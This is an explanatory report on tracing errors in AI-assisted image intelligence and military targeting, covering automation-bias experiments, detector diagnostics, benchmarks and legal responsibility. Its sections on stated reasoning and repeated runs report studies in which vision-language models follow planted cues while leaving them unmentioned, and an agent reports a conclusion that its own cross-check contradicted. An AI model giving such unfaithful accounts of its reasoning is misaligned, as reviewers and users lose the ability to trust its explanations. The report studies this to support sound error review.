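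*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. It compares the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants, who had all attended university and were 25 or younger. It measures automation bias using only the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of the rounds.

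Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets wrongly followed the AI only 20 times, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier, before ChatGPT and similar tools became common. Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so evidence on working analysts is scarce.

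Radiologists deferred far more often in an experiment published in 2023. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
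|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists may have differed from the cadets partly because they gave their ratings with the suggestion already available, whereas the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the radiologists' system was simulated, so the figures measure people's response to supposed AI advice and may not carry over to a real product. The comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the same mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without a suggestion.

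One might expect an analyst to trust software less after seeing it fail, especially if it misses a bomber in plain view. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on 577 US adults with an AI tool that draws diagrams. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five, either the simplest or the most complex of the ten. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

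The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures. Failures on simple diagrams did not reduce the bids significantly more than failures on complex ones. If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents to them. They therefore bid too little for a good tool and did not lower their bids enough when it failed more often, although they may also have doubted their own ability to write instructions for it. Drawing diagrams differs greatly from reading images, but the result is a reason not to assume that analysts will learn a detector's weaknesses by watching it fail.

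### Omission errors

These experiments mostly measure errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong output. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Missing the bomber under the netting was an error of omission if the analyst took the absence of a box to mean the northern end was clear. Kahn and colleagues could not test for such errors because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

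Eye tracking shows one way omissions could arise. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read, with and without an approved AI system, 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With the AI, the radiologists looked at the lesion area longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) but covered less of the breast (9.5 percent instead of 11.1). They were better overall at distinguishing cancers from healthy cases, and Gommers and colleagues describe the search as more efficient.

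Covering less of the image is more efficient as long as the software marks the right places. But a reader who does so is less likely to find a cancer that the software missed, and an average over all cases can hide that loss. Boxes don't always have the same effect. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study of chest X-rays, readers took longer when the software displayed boxes, and their gaze changed differently from that of Gommers's radiologists.

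Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research suggesting that time limits increase automation bias, but their own experiment cannot isolate the effect because the harder rounds combined less time with better-hidden aircraft and always came last. In those rounds, people switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after advice from the AI and 4.1 points more often after advice from a human. Difficulty seems to have made them more open to advice in general.

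Workload could produce omissions by reducing the time left to search unmarked ground. An analyst who has to read 400 images in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If an image has eight boxes and each takes five seconds to check, 32 seconds remain for the unmarked ground. At 600 images a day, only 8 seconds remain. Increasing the workload by half therefore cuts the time for unmarked ground by three-quarters, because the analyst has to respond to every box but is not required to look elsewhere.

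Accurate software makes that search harder to justify. Suppose the detector finds 98 percent of aircraft and the average image contains two. A perfect search of the unmarked ground would find, on average, only one more aircraft in every 25 images. At 30 seconds an image, that is more than 12 minutes of searching for each aircraft found. Many analysts under pressure would give up the search, and a supervisor who set the pace might approve. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found a related pattern in experiments, where people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

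*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that when AI sorts scans into groups with different expected cancer rates, radiologists unconsciously change how much evidence they require. An analyst who opens a folder labelled "low priority" might do the same.

An analyst can also miss a target in an unmarked area for reasons unrelated to the machine. People who have found one target often miss the next, a problem that radiologists call satisfaction of search. An analyst who has just confirmed six bombers may overlook the seventh for this reason, and could have done so even if a colleague, rather than the machine, had marked the six.

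### Blind rereading, planted cases and early interviews

Having analysts who don't know the outcome reread the image can help tell the four errors apart. Half of them see the image with the original six boxes, and half see it without any. After they report a count, the reviewer places neutral markers at several points, including the netting, and asks them what is at each one.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
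|---|---|
| Both groups miss the bomber but identify it once marked | It was hard to find |
| Readers see only rough ground even at the marker | It was hard to recognise |
| Readers see an aircraft but call it a decoy | It was easy to misjudge |
| Mainly readers who saw the boxes leave it out | The software influenced the count |

Reviewers have to withhold anything that reveals the answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents read mammograms first without AI and then with it, and did not see earlier reports, laboratory results or later outcomes. In the airfield case, reviewers would similarly hide later images and the corrected assessment.

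Rereading shows how competent people respond to the image. To learn how analysts behave at their own desks, an agency can plant images with known contents in the ordinary queue. To test for omissions, it would remove the software's box from a real aircraft and leave the others in place. It would then compare the results with those from a similar set of images read with the software switched off. If analysts miss 18 of 60 aircraft in the first set and 9 of 60 in the second, the software probably accounts for about half of the misses in the first. The difference of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the agency would need more cases before relying on this estimate.

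Planted cases, like any deliberately wrong advice, have to be rare, or they will change how much analysts trust the detector. The advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft experiments and 30 percent of the time in the second set of mammograms. People may defer more to a detector that rarely fails. The agency also has to remove the planted images before anyone acts on them or adds them to the database. If it uses the results to discipline individuals, analysts will start looking for the tests.

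An interview can recover reasons that a log leaves out, if it takes place before the analyst knows the outcome. The interviewer should begin with open questions, such as which areas the analyst checked, what they considered and rejected, and how certain the count was. Questions about the boxes should come last, because mentioning them earlier suggests an explanation.

Once an error comes to light, it is difficult to interview the analyst before they learn of it, because correcting a report that someone may act on is more urgent. The agency can instead interview analysts about a random sample of reports on the day they write them. A 2 percent sample will cover only about one error in fifty, but it will also show how analysts work when nothing goes wrong. If most analysts say that they never search beyond the boxes, the office has a problem with its procedure, regardless of which analyst missed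 the bomber.

### When "automation bias" is unsupported

One wrong report that agrees with the software cannot establish automation bias, because the analyst might have made the same mistake without it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), both with and without AI. The comparison below covers the readings in which the AI raised a false alarm.

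| Experience | Readings with some suspicion, without AI | With the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 11 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Moderate | 12 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Extensive | 11 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The AI probably did not cause all 50 suspicious readings in the last column, because the same readers were suspicious 34 times without it. Its false alarms clearly influenced the inexperienced readers, but they would probably have been suspicious in about half of those 23 readings anyway. The figures show no sign that the AI made a difference to the most experienced readers. Each group had only 30 readings, and some suspicion is not yet a diagnosis, but without the unaided readings nobody could have separated the AI's influence from the readers' own tendency to be suspicious. If a detector had been running during the Kabul strike, a reviewer could easily have blamed the misread video on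 trust in the software.

An analyst who defers to an AI may also defer to people. The cadets switched almost as often on a human analyst's advice as on the AI's, and nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. If an analyst would have deferred to a colleague just as readily, warnings about AI are unlikely to solve the problem.

If the software is nearly always correct when it disagrees with the analyst, following it may even have been the right policy. Analysts may also be following orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation's decisions are at fault, not a biased operator.

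People can also err by rejecting a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. An investigator who expects automation bias in every joint error would misdiagnose a case like this.

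To attribute an error to automation bias, a reviewer needs evidence that the analyst knew what the software had or hadn't marked, that similar analysts make the error less often without the software, and that the software's record did not justify relying on it in such cases. Without that evidence, the reviewer can report that the analyst and the software made the same error, and that the reason for the analyst's error is unknown.

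## Finding out why the algorithm erred

An algorithm's errors are easier to test than an analyst's because a reviewer can run the algorithm repeatedly. The tests below start with the one that takes the least effort, and all use the same example. The agency uses its bomber detector, version 5.2 with a threshold of 0.60, at an airfield in the far north. A January image shows a bomber on a snow-covered apron. The detector draws no box, and the analyst reports that the apron is empty. The engineers had built and tested the detector mainly on desert airfields.

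### Reproducing the output

The reviewer first reruns the stored detector with its original settings, this time including the candidates that the display hid because they scored below the threshold.

If the rerun draws a box where the log shows none, the stored version, image or settings differ from those used in January. Someone may have updated the software, or another program may have shrunk the image before the detector received it. The reviewer should examine how the agency ran the system before drawing conclusions about the model.

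If the rerun also draws no box, the hidden scores can help narrow down the cause. If no candidate box covers the bomber at any score, the model or its training data is the more likely cause. If the bomber has a score below the threshold, the threshold may be the cause. Other settings can also hide an object. For example, detectors usually delete boxes that overlap heavily to avoid marking one aircraft twice, but this may remove the box for one of two bombers parked close together. In the example, the bomber has a score of 0.47.

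### Threshold and calibration

To check how a lower threshold would affect other images, the reviewer needs two sets of images with known contents, one from deserts and one with snow. The results below are invented. Both sets have the same number of images, and each contains 100 bombers.

| Images | Threshold | Bombers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.60 | 92 | 10 |
| Desert | 0.40 | 95 | 25 |
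| Snow | 0.60 | 58 | 8 |
| Snow | 0.40 | 81 | 35 |

In the desert, lowering the threshold to 0.40 finds three more bombers but adds 15 false alarms, so the engineers had good reason to choose 0.60. On snow, the same change finds 23 more bombers and adds 27 false alarms, a trade-off many agencies would accept. The mistake was using the desert setting on snow without checking it.

At a threshold of 0.60, the detector misses 42 bombers on snow and 8 in the desert, a difference of 34. Lowering the threshold would recover 23 of the bombers missed on snow, leaving 11 more misses than in the desert. Those 11 suggest a problem with the model or its training data. The other 23 come from an interaction between the threshold and the model, because either a lower threshold or a model that scored bombers on snow as highly as bombers on sand would recover them.

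The same figures show whether the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. Of the desert boxes that scored between 0.40 and 0.60, 3 out of 18 were bombers (17 percent). On snow, 23 out of 50 were (46 percent). A box that scored 0.47 was therefore probably not a bomber if it was in the desert, but might well have been one on snow. If the scores are accurate on ordinary images but not on images like the one in question, the detector was probably used outside the conditions it was tested in. If they are inaccurate on all kinds of images, the detector is badly calibrated. The reviewer needs far more than 18 boxes to tell, since 3 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 41 percent.

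Language models can state their confidence as a number, which needs the same check. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve AI agents raw satellite archives and asked them about changes on the ground. Claude Sonnet 5.5 stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The three worst models on this measure scored 63 to 67 percent. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, was 25.7 percentage points less accurate on questions that required mapping from images, but lowered its stated confidence by only 0.03.

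### Comparing the image with the training data

Detectors often do much worse on images unlike those they learned from, a problem called domain shift. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes changes in the image itself, caused by a different sensor, resolution or light, from changes in the mix of objects and changes in their surroundings. The surroundings change, for example, when a detector that learned to find cars in streets has to find them in car parks. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) adds differences in viewing angle, road networks and vehicle types. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) treats camouflage as a further shift, and notes that images of camouflaged military vehicles are particularly hard to collect and label in quantity.

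The reviewer counts how many training images share the season, sensor, angle, region and camouflage of the image the algorithm got wrong. If that image shows snow and only 60 of 50,000 training images do, the shortage is a plausible cause of the error. Some detectors still work on scenes that were rare in their training data, though, so retraining with more snow images is a better test.

Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, did something similar for vehicle detectors. They trained three types of detector on each of three sets of aerial photographs and tested all nine on 5,453 artificial images. The score was average precision, which combines misses and false alarms across all thresholds, so a detector with an excellent score can still be run at a bad threshold. All nine detectors were weak on urban scenes,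 seven on industrial scenes and two on deserts.

Adding real photographs of the weak scenes to the training data improved eight of the nine. In one case, about 4,300 extra images, or 3 percent of the original training set, raised average precision from 81.6 to 95.0 percent. With one of the three training sets, adding the same number of randomly chosen images instead made two of the detector types worse on most scenes. The gain therefore came from the choice of images rather than the larger training set alone. However, these scores come from artificial test images. Panev and colleagues also varied season and weather but reported results only by type of scene.

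If training the detector on extra snow images fixes the January failure and training it on the same number of extra desert images doesn't, the training data caused the failure. If the detector still fails after training on plenty of snow images, the cause may be the model's design or an image too poor to show the bomber. The reviewer also has to compare the image with the test conditions listed in the detector's documentation. If those conditions include only deserts, whoever sent the detector north used it outside its tested range. If the detector was documented as working well in all seasons but nobody tested it on snow, the problem began with the testing.

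### Looking for wrong labels

Having many snow images in the training set won't help if their labels are wrong. To check, the reviewer asks experts who haven't seen the model's output to relabel a sample of the training images most like the January one. If they find many aircraft on snow that the original labellers left unmarked, the model may have learned to treat such aircraft as background. Correcting the labels and retraining would test this.

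How people made the labels also matters. Panev and colleagues had two AI models propose boxes around vehicles, which a person then accepted or rejected. The person approved only 58.5 percent of the 53,885 boxes proposed for the artificial images. This method saves a great deal of work, because checking a box takes about a second and drawing one takes about 26. But someone who can only accept or reject boxes cannot add a vehicle that both models missed. If the reviewer's own test images are missing labels in the same way, correct detections will count as false alarms, as happened with the search and rescue images.

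### Editing the image

Tests on groups of images show what usually goes wrong, but to explain an error in a particular image, the reviewer can change one feature of it and run the detector again. If replacing the snow around the bomber with bare concrete raises its score from 0.47 to 0.75, the snow probably mattered. If the score rises only when the reviewer shortens the shadows, the low winter sun is a better explanation. Either result points to a condition the model handles badly, and the training data may show why.

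Editing software can also change parts of the picture it was meant to leave alone, so the reviewer needs a control in which the same software redraws the image without changing its content. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used such a control on 500 photographs and a vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text. Removing an object changed the model's answer in 9.4 percent of cases, and redrawing the photograph changed it in 3.6 percent. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the figures were 13.8 and 8.0 percent. Because redrawing alone can change the answer, one changed answer after one edit is weak evidence that the edited content mattered.

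Altering the data can also reveal whether a model recognises a faulty sensor. In most of their tests of this kind, Zhang and colleagues scaled one satellite's readings by up to 20 percent from 2018 onward. The agents could have detected the change by comparing that satellite with others, but 53.5 percent of the answers that had been right became wrong. As a control, the researchers removed a random 5 percent of clear images, which changed only 12 percent. Among the wrong runs, 21 percent reported a break in the data and 3.5 percent attributed it to the instrument. One agent noted that a second satellite showed no significant decline in vegetation, but reported a decline anyway. When this happens in a real case, the reviewer should record both the faulty sensor data and the model's failure to cross-check.

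### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a model's output. If the map for the January image highlights the snow, an investigator may be tempted to conclude that the snow caused the error without checking further.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, summarises reasons for caution from earlier research. Some methods produce maps that are insensitive to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so those maps cannot show what the model learned. In another test, researchers removed the pixels that the methods ranked as important and retrained the model. Several methods identified important pixels about as well as a random ranking did. Changes to the image too small for a person to see can also alter the map.

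Most tests of saliency maps remove the highlighted pixels and measure how far the model's certainty falls. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which examines these tests on satellite scenes, explains that this favours maps of small features. Removing a few pixels from a pond makes the model less certain that there is water, but removing the same number from a forest that fills the image changes little, even if the map of the forest is correct.

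Panev and colleagues add that maps highlight regions but don't isolate the effect of a scene-wide condition such as season. A map that highlights the apron doesn't show whether the snow, the glare or the bomber's faint outline lowered the score. The map can suggest which edit to try, and the result of that edit provides the evidence.

### A language model's stated reasoning

A vision-language model can explain its answer in sentences, which makes the explanation more persuasive but not more reliable. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can reach a right answer through steps that misdescribe the image, or describe the image correctly and still answer wrongly. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, altered the visual and textual steps in models' reasoning to see how much the answers changed, and concluded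 that the visual part was not faithful.

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to questions about 50 pictures of coloured polygons. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had answered all of these questions correctly without any cue. When they added marks to the picture that endorsed a wrong answer, the model chose that answer in 88 percent of cases. In 80 percent of all cases, it did so without mentioning the marks. When they added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model's explanations became more open, but its answers became worse. It left the cues unmentioned in only 12 percent of cases, but chose the wrong answer in 98 percent.

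Of the 49 wrong answers that followed both cues, 35 had explanations that mentioned only the written hint. In a separate comparison on 40 pictures, asking the model to give its evidence and acknowledge any cues eliminated the silent errors, but the model still chose the wrong answer 39 times. Three of the four models tested on polygons made more errors but fewer silent ones when the written hint was added to the marks. All four models were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

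A database entry shown beside a satellite image works much like a written hint. If a model reports bombers and cites a 2024 entry, the entry may have determined the answer or only been mentioned in passing. An entry the model doesn't cite may still have influenced the answer. To find out, the reviewer has to run the model again without the entry.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* found a weak link between what eight open models mentioned and what affected their answers. The correlation between mentioning an object and being affected by its removal averaged 0.30 and 0.26 on two datasets when the models answered first and explained afterwards, and 0.20 and 0.13 when they reasoned first. A reviewer can therefore use stated reasoning to get ideas about what to test, but should not treat it as proof of what did or did not cause an error.

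### Rates instead of single replays

A language model's answers can vary between runs, so a single replay cannot establish whether the model was at fault. Zhang and colleagues asked each question three times. The six leading models gave 347 wrong answers, 121 of them (35 percent) to questions that the same model answered correctly on another attempt. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right in 62.1 percent of single runs, but it answered only 41.2 percent of questions correctly all three times.

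A reviewer needs roughly 85 runs to estimate an error rate of about one in three to within 10 percentage points. If the error appears in 95 of 100 runs, the likely cause is the model or its instructions. If it appears in only 5, the model usually gets the case right, and a procedure that relied on a single run contributed to the failure.

Comparing good and bad runs can also reveal the cause. One question was whether winters after 2013 had fewer days of snow. All 13 runs that defined winter as October to April or longer found the decrease, and none of the 10 that included only December to February did. GPT-6.1 Sol used both definitions in different runs. A clearer question might have prevented the error, so the instructions are part of the cause.

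### Performance on satellite imagery

Published tests give a rough idea of what to expect from vision-language models. *EarthRecord* gave agents up to four decades of data on 56 sites, programming tools but no internet access, and up to an hour per question. A question counted as correct only if the agent answered it correctly in all three runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 85.4 percent of the 226 answerable questions, GPT-6 Sol on 84.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra on 77.0 percent. The two weakest models did worse than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

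On questions about forests, lakes, fires and towns, the six leading models got 92.0 percent right when they could compute the answer from measurements in the archive, such as a trend in greenness, but 61.1 percent when they had to map something from images. Astra lost points partly because it declined to answer in 39 percent of its runs on questions about what was on the ground. Landsat, one of the main sources, has pixels 30 metres wide, so a 40-metre bomber would be little more than a pixel long.

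*RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat older models on 10,738 sharper images of military sites, such as airports, radar stations and launch sites. The models had no special training for the test, and most questions offered four possible answers.

| Model | Average score | Counting objects | Drawing a box around a named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.4% | 59.3% | 0.0% |
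| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 61.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 59.3% | 49.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.6% | 36.9% | 25.8% |

These averages may be unreliable. Each model's published score for estimating areas is identical to its overall average, which looks like a filled-in value or a copying error. Gemini's score of zero may reflect the format of its answers more than its ability to interpret images. GPT-5.4 also drafted many of the reference answers, which people then checked. Even so, a model that can tell an airport from a radar station may be unable to count the aircraft or show where they are.

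A right answer doesn't prove that a model used the image. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *OmniEarth* that models did about as well on some tasks without the image. In *EarthRecord*, Claude Haiku 5.5 correctly answered 44 percent of the questions about what was on the ground when it had only the location, but only 23 percent when it also had the satellite data. A reviewer can check whether a model relied on the image by withholding it and asking again. Fu and colleagues also found that 19 models did worse with noise, blur and unfamiliar types of image such as radar, so a score from clear photographs is weak evidence of how well a model will read a hazy radar image.

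### What a vendor has to disclose

An agency that buys a detector or its output can run these tests only if the vendor provides the following.

| Test | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Reproduction | The exact version in working order, with the steps that prepare each image |
| Threshold | The scores below the threshold, and the images on which engineers set it |
| Calibration | Test results by score, season, sensor and region |
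| Training data | Counts of training images under the same conditions, and the range the vendor tested |
| Labels | The labelling instructions, who or what drew the boxes, and a sample to recheck |
| Edits and repeated runs | Permission to run altered images many times |

An agency with a working copy of the algorithm and its own labelled images can test the threshold, check calibration and edit images without further help, but it cannot examine training data or labels that the vendor keeps secret. This secrecy also makes published scores harder to trust, because the model may have trained on the test questions. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026) rates this risk as medium when a developer has not fully disclosed the training data, even if nobody has found an overlap.

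A vendor can protect its training images by supplying only the number of images for each season and sensor, or by letting a cleared reviewer inspect a sample on its premises. If the model runs on the vendor's own servers, the contract must also require the vendor to keep old versions, because an error may surface after the vendor has retired the version that made it. If the vendor refuses access, the reviewer can still report that the detector fails on snow, but cannot say whether the model's design, its training images or their labels caused the failure.

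## Moving from cause to responsibility

A person's causal share in an error does not establish whether that person was at fault. A component can help cause an error without being faulty, as the computer search did in the Mayfield case. A person can also be at fault without having affected the outcome. Supervisor C's 20-second approval at the airfield may have breached a duty to review the assessment, even though a longer look at the text would not have exposed the error.

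### Control, knowledge and duty

Most accounts of responsibility in ethics and law set three conditions. The person must have had control, meaning the time, information and authority to do something that would have made the harm less likely. They must have known about the risk or had good reason to find out. They must also have had a duty to act, whether from the law, their job or the ordinary obligation not to endanger others.

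The warehouse example shows how these conditions apply. A 2019 database entry still listed the building as an ammunition depot after a furniture maker had moved in. Suppose that in 2026 software proposes the building as a target, an analyst and a supervisor approve the proposal, and a commander orders a strike that kills six workers. Without the entry the workers would still be alive, but the analyst who wrote it in 2019 isn't responsible for their deaths, because it was true at the time and rechecking it was someone else's job.

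The table gives invented facts about six other people.

| Person | Control | Knowledge | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Could open a recent image, but had 30 seconds per target | Saw "ammunition depot" with no date | Check each proposal |
| Supervisor | Set the pace of the queue | Knew that analysts rarely opened images | Make sure the checks happen |
| Commander | Could delay or refuse the strike | Knew that software had proposed the target, but never asked how old the data was | Take feasible steps to verify the target |
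| Procurement official | Could have insisted on a test with old entries | Knew that the database contained some | Confirm that the software suits its use |
| Model developer | Could have made the software use the date of the last check | Knew that the database stored it | Meet the contract and warn of known limits |
| Database owner | Could recheck old entries or hide them | Had a report that 40 percent were over five years old | Keep the entries current |

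The analyst bears little responsibility on these facts, because nothing on the screen singled out the warehouse and the queue left no time to open an image of every target. The analyst would bear much more if the software had displayed "last checked 2019" and the analyst had dismissed the warning. The supervisor set the pace that made checking impractical and knew it had that effect. If headquarters had imposed that pace over the supervisor's written objection, most of the responsibility would move to whoever overruled the objection.

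The commander did not know that the entry was old, but ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who has a duty to verify a target and doesn't ask. How much checking the duty requires depends on the urgency. It requires more for a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow than for a launcher that may be about to fire.

The procurement official and the developer acted long before the strike and had never heard of the warehouse. To be responsible, they need only have foreseen that old entries would produce false targets, not that this building would be attacked. If the developer warned the agency in writing that the software ignored dates, the developer has a good defence, and the case against the official who accepted the software anyway is stronger.

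The database owner most clearly meets all three conditions, unless the agency refused to provide the staff. Rechecking 10,000 entries at an hour each would occupy about six people for a year, so an owner with one assistant lacked control, even if the job description required the checks. Several people can be fully responsible for the same deaths. Like the degrees of responsibility in a causal model, these judgements don't have to add up to one, so a finding against the database owner does not reduce the commander's responsibility.

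### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. The makers and operators of such machines cannot fully predict or control what they will do, so it would be unfair to hold those people responsible. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If a weapon selects surrendering soldiers as its target without human input, the programmer did not choose that target, the commander could not control the selection, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

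Those who deny the gap reply that people chose to deploy the system. An agency that uses a detector with a known rate of false alarms cannot predict which alarm will be false, but it has accepted that some will be. This reply works well for the warehouse, where several people could have foreseen the problem. It is weaker when people have tested a system thoroughly and it then fails in a way nobody had reason to expect. They chose to take a small risk, but they may have been right to take it. Someone still has to compensate the victims and repair the system, although nobody deserves blame for the deaths.

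Such accidents also happen without AI, as when a normally reliable missile malfunctions. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller therefore argues that the gap is a concern only if autonomous weapons systems (AWS) make it larger than it already is with human soldiers. Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, replies to him in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025). She agrees that a gap already exists but denies that anyone has to accept it as inevitable. She also doubts that the comparison is possible, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. In addition, human and machine errors increasingly arise within one system, in which people label the data and write the target profiles while software influences their decisions.

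Heller's comparison can help an official decide whether to adopt a weapon, but it does not help someone reviewing a past error, because the number of mistakes that soldiers would have made elsewhere does not affect who should answer for this one.

### Many hands

In intelligence work, the difficulty is more often that too many people were involved. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed and by whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected both holding whoever is at the top responsible for everything and blaming the organisation as a whole.

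Bo cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how this works in air strikes. The person who estimates civilian casualties may feel the commander forced them to give an unrealistic figure. The commander may believe the strike was within acceptable limits and the information was good. When civilians die, everyone involved can attribute the deaths to someone else's part of the process.

AI adds people, such as labellers, testers and vendors, and more points where one person's work depends on another's. The developer of the targeting software may have assumed that the agency kept its database entries current, while the database owner assumed that the software would account for their age. Both assumptions could be honest and reasonable. A reviewer should therefore list the risks that people knew about and ask whose job it was to deal with each. If it was nobody's job, the reviewer should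 examine whoever connected the software to the database without assigning it to anyone.

### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is hard to divide, the person closest to the accident often gets all of it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can likewise absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the people who built it. Bo cites her research on aviation, where responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

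Analysts who approve machine-proposed targets are exposed in the same way. Bo quotes a report in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that Israel used to mark people as targets in Gaza. An unnamed source said that staff would normally spend about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male. Someone working at that speed has the formal power to reject a target but little practical ability to find a reason to. Bo also mentions forced errors, which are human mistakes that earlier features of the system made inevitable.

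Sometimes the person closest to an error is at fault. An analyst who had an hour, a clear image and a warning may have been careless. Giving the case to fresh analysts under the original conditions can help distinguish carelessness from the effect of those conditions. If 18 out of 20 make the same mistake, the conditions probably caused it, but if only two do, the reviewer has good reason to look more closely at what the original analyst did.

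### Criminal responsibility and honest mistakes

A criminal conviction normally requires a prohibited act, a guilty state of mind and, where the crime involves a harmful result, a causal link between the two. For wrong assessments, the state of mind is usually the obstacle to conviction. The table applies the main distinctions to the analyst who approved the warehouse.

| What the analyst thought | Legal term | Enough for the war crime of attacking civilians? |
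|---|---|---|
| Knew it was a furniture factory and wanted it hit | Intent | Yes |
| Saw sofas on the loading dock, suspected the truth and approved anyway | Recklessness | Disputed |
| Never thought of opening the image that showed the sofas | Negligence | Normally not |
| Checked carefully and believed it was a depot | Reasonable mistake of fact | No |

A mistake of fact is a false belief about the circumstances, such as what a building contains. It defeats a charge that requires intent, because someone who honestly believes a building is a depot does not intend to attack civilians. The belief does not have to be reasonable, so a careless analyst may escape a war crimes charge and still deserve discipline.

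According to Bo, war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent. She expects AI to shift the question towards knowledge and risk, so that courts would consider which dangers the user could foresee and understand. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), which presents her analysis of that strike, already refers to "intent, knowledge, or recklessness". The required mental state is therefore less settled than the term "direct intent" suggests.

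According to the same analysis, failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the guilty state of mind. Reviewers should draw this inference cautiously because they are judging with hindsight. A log showing that the analyst opened a warning about the entry's age is much better evidence of recklessness than the age alone.

Responsibility can also extend to the people who set up the software. According to the Asser Institute, targeting platforms let planners choose their datasets and include functions that flag how recent the data is. If a military fed such a system outdated data, failing to configure it properly would itself violate the duty to take feasible precautions.

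Bo expects more cases to involve omissions, since people increasingly supervise targeting software and their most likely failure is not intervening. She also warns that an opaque model could make causation impossible to test. That may be too pessimistic for a detector that investigators can rerun, because they can show that it fails on snow without understanding how it works. They would still have to prove that the accused could have foreseen the failure. As of her 2025 article, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system, so these expectations remain untested.

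### Commanders and states

A commander who orders an unlawful attack can be directly guilty of that act. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that covers crimes other people commit. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control, but only if they knew or, in the circumstances, should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

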